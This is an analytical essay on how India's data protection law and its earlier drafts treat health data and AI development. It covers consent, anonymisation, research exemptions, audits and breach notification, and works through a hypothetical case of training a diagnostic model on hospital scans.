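*Do We Need a Separate Health Data Law in India?* (Bedi and Mohandas, 2025) summarises three roundtables that CIS held in May, August and October 2024. The participants included medical professionals, lawyers, academics, civil society workers and people from startups. CIS asked them where India's health data laws and policies fell short, and whether the country needed a separate law or could regulate the data in other ways.

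The participants reached no consensus. The summary does not include their names or the number who held each view, so it shows the range of opinions but not how common each one was.

One participant wanted the law to distinguish sensitive data again, fearing that others could otherwise easily access someone's health status or sexual history. Participants also suggested that companies processing health data could qualify as significant data fiduciaries because the data is sensitive.

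Informed consent had no agreed meaning. A medical professional said that in their practice it applied only to treatment, while research on patient data went through an ethics board. At the third roundtable, participants discussing AI pointed out that consenting to a medical procedure is different from consenting to the use of one's data to train AI. A patient who has to sign a single form covering both before an operation has little real choice. One suggestion was to let patients agree to each use separately and change their minds later.

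The Act's consent rules support this distinction. Training a model is not necessary for an operation, so a hospital that relied on consent would have to state it as a separate purpose. But the Act exempts research that meets certain standards, and a hospital that qualified for the exemption would not need consent.

Participants also discussed sharing data with technology companies. Under non-binding guidelines from the Indian Council of Medical Research, a screening committee should approve such sharing, institutions should remove identifying details first, and collaborators outside India should receive only 10 per cent of the total data. Startups want more data, especially records that follow patients over many years.

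The authors make their own recommendations in a separate chapter. In the short term, they propose adding health provisions to the Act and training healthcare providers in data security. In the long term, they want a separate law with its own regulator, policies on the use of health data in AI, and narrower exemptions for the state in healthcare. But they conclude that whether a central law is feasible needs more research, and that amending existing laws might be enough. Mohandas had been more confident in her 2024 article, where she called a separate law "a much better option" than relying on a general one.

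### The case for a separate law

In 2018, India's health ministry published a draft health data law, the Digital Information Security in Healthcare Act (DISHA). It would have required a patient's explicit permission each time someone used or transmitted her data, and notice to her each time someone accessed it. It would also have set up national and state authorities to oversee the system. The government reportedly merged DISHA into the general data protection law to avoid duplication.

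This history is the best argument for Mohandas's proposal. The government abandoned a health law because the general law would cover the subject, and the 2019 Bill did make health data a protected category. The 2022 draft removed that category, which left health data with neither its own law nor the special protection meant to replace it.

DISHA would be difficult to copy, however. It banned commercial use of health data even after anonymisation, and barred access by insurers, employers and drug companies. A company developing a diagnostic tool for sale could not have trained it on hospital scans with the names removed. Naithani would ban commercial use only for identifiable health data. Mohandas recommended a law like DISHA without discussing whether it should keep DISHA's broader ban.

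Some roundtable participants doubted that the central government was the right body to regulate health data. The Constitution gives the states responsibility for public health and hospitals, and a central regulator could leave patients unsure where to complain. This is a real difficulty, but it probably doesn't rule out central regulation. Parliament has already passed the Mental Healthcare Act 2017, and the Act itself will apply to hospitals in every state. A law confined to data would interfere less with the states than one that also governed hospital systems.

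Participants also objected that a new law would take too much time and staff. They said the Act had taken seven years, by their count, and still had no Rules or functioning Board in 2024. This objection has grown stronger. The Rules now exist, but the Board still had no members in mid-November 2026. A second regulator would compete with the Board for scarce expertise, and judging by Mohandas's own figures, many hospitals would struggle to comply with a second set of rules.

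Others argued that binding medical rules already provide much of the protection needed. Doctors who break the Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 can lose their licences, and the guidelines allow AI to support a doctor but not to advise patients. Another participant replied that these rules apply only to medical practitioners and so do not cover the many companies that now collect health data. Bedi and Mohandas agreed. The reply is convincing, because a company that sells fitness trackers, for example, has no medical licence to lose.

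Adding health provisions to the Act would close that gap without creating a second regulator. An amendment could define health data, require explicit consent for it and restore the limit on employers, but Parliament would have to pass it. From May 2027, the government could act faster by naming hospitals and health apps as a class under section 10. That would require audits and impact assessments, but it would not stop an employer from using a worker's medical records without her consent.

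## What the law asks of those who build and use AI

India has no statute on AI, and *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* (Kazia and Kittane, 2026) reports that the government does not foresee one. The Act, which does not mention AI, will therefore be the main law that applies to a company that trains a model on personal data or a bank that uses one to screen borrowers. The 2019 Bill included a clause on AI that would have loosened the rules.

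### The sandbox

Clause 40 required the Data Protection Authority to set up a sandbox for AI, machine learning and other emerging technology "in public interest". A company could apply once the Authority had certified its policy for building privacy into its products. The sandbox would relax the company's duties to state a purpose, limit what it collected, delete old data, and process data fairly and with consent.

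Sinha and colleagues objected that sandboxes normally relax barriers to market entry, such as the capital a new financial company must hold, whereas Clause 40 would have relaxed protections for the public. The contrast is less sharp than they made it, because capital requirements also protect a bank's customers. But customers can usually decide whether to try an experimental bank, while people whose data a company already held might never have learned that it was being used in the sandbox.

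They also wrote that "fostering innovation" could not constitutionally justify limits on a fundamental right. This is too broad, since the *Puttaswamy* judgment lists encouraging innovation among the state's legitimate aims. The sandbox would have been easier to challenge as disproportionate, because developers could often recruit volunteers or test a system on invented data, and the Bill did not require companies to try these options first.

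The 2021 Bill made the sandbox optional by changing "shall" to "may". Bedi and Mohandas repeated the objection and added that the Reserve Bank of India already ran a sandbox for banking, so a financial technology company might not have known which regulator's data rules to follow.

The Act has no sandbox. However, for five years after the Act commences, section 17(5) lets the government exempt companies it chooses from any provision. The section does not limit this power to trials or to technology in the public interest, so the government could grant broader exemptions than Clause 40 offered.

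### Automated decisions

The 2019 Bill did not require a company to tell people when software made decisions about them. The Srikrishna committee had thought this unnecessary because anyone harmed could take legal action. Sinha and colleagues wanted the company's notice to disclose automated decisions and profiling, which means using people's data to analyse or predict their behaviour. People could then raise problems with the company directly, without adding to the Authority's work.

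If a bank's software rejects a loan application, an applicant who thinks a bank officer read her file has no reason to ask about the software. The proposed notice would correct her mistake, but it would not tell her why the software rejected her or entitle her to a human review. Europe's GDPR goes further by restricting important decisions made by software alone. To protect borrowers, the CIS authors also proposed removing credit scoring from the purposes for which the Authority could waive consent.

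The committee's answer depended on people being able to prove harm. The 2019 Bill defined harm to include discriminatory treatment and the denial of a service after an "evaluative decision", and let victims seek compensation. Sinha and colleagues found parts of this definition so subjective that people would struggle to use it. The Act drops both the definition and the right to compensation, so the case for telling people about automated decisions is stronger than it was in 2020.

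The 2021 Bill came closest to regulating algorithms directly. The parliamentary committee added a duty for companies to publish information about the fairness of the algorithms or methods they used to process personal data. Bedi and Mohandas did not discuss this duty in their comments on the Bill, and the Act does not include it.

The Act requires a company to keep personal data complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data to make a decision that affects the person. This would help an applicant whose bank had recorded her income wrongly, but not one whose bank had her correct address and used a model that gave lower scores to everyone in her neighbourhood.

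### Data outside the main rules

Developers can avoid many of the Act's duties by using anonymised data. The 2019 Bill defined anonymisation as an irreversible process that met the Authority's standards. Sinha and colleagues doubted that anonymisation is ever irreversible. They cited cases in which supposedly anonymous data revealed the home addresses of American taxi drivers and the health records of individual Australians.

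Their solutions included deleting the word "irreversible" and borrowing Brazil's test, under which data counts as anonymous if no one could identify the person using reasonable technical means available at the time. That test is more realistic but also easier to pass, so more data would lose the law's protection. A dataset that passes may also fail a few years later, when better tools for matching records exist.

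The Act sets no standard for anonymisation, so developers have to judge for themselves when they have removed enough identifying information. It also omits the 2019 Bill's offence of re-identifying people. *AI for Healthcare* (Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues, 2024) surveyed medical professionals, healthcare institutions and technology companies in India. In the survey, 86 per cent of respondents at healthcare institutions and 78 per cent of those at technology companies said they anonymised personal information. The sample was not representative, and the self-reported answers do not show how well the organisations anonymised the data.

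Public data is a larger exception. The Act does not apply to personal data that the person has made public herself, or that someone else was legally required to publish. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*, which predates the Rules, calls this a "blanket exemption". Singapore lets companies use public data without consent, but their other duties still apply. The GDPR has no such exemption.

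A developer may therefore copy a woman's public posts to train a chatbot without telling her or keeping the copies secure. The Act still applies to a photo of her that a friend posted, but software that collects millions of pages will struggle to distinguish it from what she posted herself. The Forum also asks what happens when a person takes down a post that a developer has already copied, which the Act does not address.

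The 2019 Bill treated public data more cautiously, letting the Authority waive consent for processing it after weighing five considerations. Sinha and colleagues kept this waiver for public data but wanted any processing to be necessary and proportionate. Their approach would have kept scraped data subject to the law.

The Forum identifies another gap in the Act, which covers processing abroad only if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. The 2019 Bill also covered profiling them. Under the Act, a foreign company with no Indian customers could profile Indians without having any duties. The gap matters less for the big chatbot companies because they have Indian users, although they could argue that collecting training data is not connected with serving those users.

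### Research and start-ups

The Act exempts processing for research, archiving and statistics if it follows government standards and does not lead to a decision about a particular person. In its comments on draft Rule 15, on these standards, the Centre for Internet and Society accepted that consent requirements could hinder research. But it warned that a laboratory set up by a company such as Google or Meta could claim the exemption and keep its results within the company. It suggested requiring researchers to publish their results or serve the public interest.

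Other countries have similar conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Singapore requires a clear public benefit, and that Japan's exemption for joint work with academic institutions excludes purely commercial purposes. Publication alone would be a weak test, because a company could publish a paper on its model's accuracy and keep the model secret. The public interest condition would be a stronger test, provided someone other than the company decided whether the research met it.

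The final Rules include neither condition. They hold research to the same Second Schedule standards that govern state benefits, such as using only necessary data and keeping it secure. This restores some of what Sinha and colleagues asked for in 2020, when they objected that the 2019 Bill no longer required exempt researchers to process data fairly, keep it secure and assess the impact on people. The Rules do not settle whether a company developing a product is doing research.

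The government may also exempt start-ups, or any other class of company, from duties such as giving notice, keeping data accurate and deleting it on time. An exempt start-up would still need informed consent, but it is hard to see how a person could give it without a notice.

Bedi and Mohandas suggested a better way to help small companies. They wanted penalties to start gradually, with warnings for first-time offenders and those who broke the law by mistake. This would reduce a start-up's risk without taking rights away from its customers.

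### Duties of significant data fiduciaries

The government may consider the volume and sensitivity of the data when it names significant data fiduciaries, as well as risks to people's rights, electoral democracy, state security and public order. The Act gives no numerical thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that the government could therefore treat AI companies according to how threatening it finds their products.

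Sinha and colleagues had raised a related concern about the 2019 Bill, which let the government name social media companies partly for their "significant impact on electoral democracy". They feared that platforms would remove too much content to avoid being named. The Act keeps electoral democracy as a factor and applies it to every kind of company. In 2022, the Centre for Internet and Society proposed including services aimed at children, which is a clearer criterion.

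A significant data fiduciary must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor. It must also carry out impact assessments, which examine how its processing could harm people and how to reduce the risk. The Centre for Internet and Society complained that the draft Rules did not explain how detailed an assessment should be or what an audit should check, so companies could use assessments as a "whitewashing tactic". The final Rules require an assessment and an audit every year but still do not specify these details.

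Sengupta and colleagues found the same problem with AI audits in healthcare. People in the sector used the term for very different checks, and the authors warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a superficial audit to look responsible. They also recognised that hospitals that can barely afford an AI system may be unable to pay for a full audit of it.

The final Rules contain one duty aimed at algorithms, which requires a significant data fiduciary to check that its technical measures, including algorithmic software, are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This is the closest the law comes to an AI safety rule, but the company does the checking itself, and it is unclear whether "rights" includes freedom from discrimination. A lender that the government has not named as a significant data fiduciary could use a biased model without having to check it.

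In *Comments and recommendations to the Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025) asked for earlier checks on a wider range of systems. They were responding to a government subcommittee that had proposed a database of AI incidents. The Centre for Internet and Society pointed out that such a database records harm after it has happened, and recommended assessing risks before anyone deploys a system. It added that public bodies may not understand the AI tools they buy well enough to recognise the risks.

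The comments also recommended duties for developers, and rights and means of redress for the people AI systems affect. They suggested audits, and reported that 77 per cent of the healthcare institutions and 64 per cent of the technology companies in the CIS survey already audited or evaluated their data privacy and security. Such checks can find an unprotected database, but they would probably miss a diagnostic tool that works badly for women.

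The ministry set up a committee in July 2025 to draft a framework for AI governance, according to the Press Information Bureau. The resulting guidelines are not legislation, so they cannot give patients or borrowers the enforceable rights the CIS authors wanted.

### Telling people about breaches

CIS changed its position on data breaches between 2020 and 2025. Under the 2019 Bill, a company would have reported a harmful breach to the Authority, which would decide whether the people affected should know. Sinha and colleagues wanted companies to tell those people directly, with narrow exceptions such as national security. They argued that a person can take precautions suited to her own situation, which a regulator may know little about. A woman hiding from a violent former husband needs to know that her address has leaked, even if a regulator would consider the leak harmless.

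The draft Rules of 2025 required companies to tell everyone affected by any data breach. The Centre for Internet and Society now thought this excessive. It recommended that companies report every breach to the Data Protection Board but tell those affected only when the risk to them was likely to be high. It did not explain why its position had changed. Only Mohandas and Bedi signed both submissions, so the new position may have come from their co-authors.

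The later position has some merit, because people who receive constant warnings may stop reading them, and the GDPR uses a similar threshold. But a company would have to judge the risk itself and would often prefer to find it low. The Board could correct a wrong judgment only if it had the staff to review every report. The final Rules kept the duty to tell everyone affected, which is closer to what CIS wanted in 2020.

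The 2025 submission also noted that the draft required a company to report any steps it had taken to limit the damage, but did not require it to take any. A company could apparently meet its reporting duty by reporting that it had done nothing.

### An example: training a model on old scans

Suppose a hospital has 40,000 chest scans, taken over ten years to treat patients. A start-up wants to use them to train a tool that detects lung disease and sell the tool to other hospitals. This example does not come from Mohandas or her co-authors, so applying their proposals to it requires inference.

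Under the 2019 Bill, the scans would have been health data, so the hospital would generally have needed explicit consent for the new purpose. It could have avoided asking patients by anonymising the scans to the Authority's standard. The Authority could also have granted a research exemption or admitted the start-up to the sandbox.

Once the Act's main duties take effect in May 2027, the hospital will still need consent, because none of the Act's legitimate uses clearly covers training a commercial product. The research exemption is the most likely way to avoid needing consent. The start-up would meet the condition that the data not be used to make decisions about the patients, since training the model involves none, but the Board or a court would have to decide whether its work was research. If the hospital removed every identifying detail, the Act would not apply. Replacing those details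 with a code that the hospital could match to a patient's name would probably not be enough.

The exemption would not cover a doctor who later used the tool to diagnose a new patient, because a diagnosis is a decision about a particular person. The hospital would need to keep the patient's data accurate, but the Act does not expressly require it to tell her that software had analysed her scan.

The CIS proposals would give patients more control. The start-up could not rely on the research exemption if it kept its results private and served only its own interests. The hospital would have to ask former patients for fresh consent, and someone would have to assess the tool's risks before hospitals used it. New patients would learn about any automated decision, although a hospital could say that the doctor made the final decision.

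But the 2020 proposal on anonymisation could undo much of this. Under the Brazilian test, the start-up might be able to use the scans once the hospital had removed identifying details, if no reasonable method could link the scans to patients. The patients would have no say, even under strict consent rules. For old medical records, the definition of anonymisation may matter more than the consent rules, which the submissions covered at greater length.

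A patient who agreed could also change her mind after the start-up had trained the model. The start-up would normally have to erase her scan, but the Act does not specify whether it would also have to retrain the model without the scan. Kawale and Aryan (2025) reported that retraining could be expensive in *Training AI models using data may need a rethink*. Industry experts told them that companies could delete the data behind a trained model without making the model less efficient. That would protect the company's investment, but the model would keep what it learned from her scan.

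### The cost of prevention

Finding 40,000 former patients would be expensive, and many would have moved or changed their phone numbers. Anirudh Burman, a researcher at the think tank Carnegie India, objected more broadly that the 2019 Bill's heavy preventive rules, which bind companies before anyone has suffered harm, would raise costs for businesses across the economy.

Health AI offers some support for his view. Outlook Business's *India’s Healthcare AI Start-ups Grapple with a Broken Data Ecosystem* describes a severe shortage of data, caused partly by uncertainty about the Act. The start-up Axone Health invents case sheets to train its models. Another start-up, Artelus, runs rural eye camps where it provides care and collects data with patients' consent. The camps show that a company can get consent for new data, but they do not help anyone who wants to use old records.

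The burden also falls unevenly. Sengupta and colleagues found that larger companies had the market power to arrange data sharing with large hospitals, while most start-ups pieced together data from several sources, including foreign ones. About 44 per cent of respondents from healthcare institutions and of medical professionals used open data from places such as the United States and Europe. A model trained on data from patients there may work less well for Indians, so a rule that keeps Indian scans out of training could harm some of the people it is meant to protect.

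The Act is only part of the problem. Outlook Business also blames fragmented hospital records, which would hold back developers under any privacy law. Uncertainty about the Act is a reason to define research and anonymisation clearly, which would help start-ups as well as patients.

Waiting for harm before acting also works badly when people cannot detect the harm. A patient whose cancer the tool missed would have little chance of tracing the error to poor training data, and the Act would not entitle her to compensation if she did. This is a good reason to require checks, even costly ones, before hospitals use a diagnostic tool, though the same checks would be excessive for a clinic that uses AI to schedule appointments.
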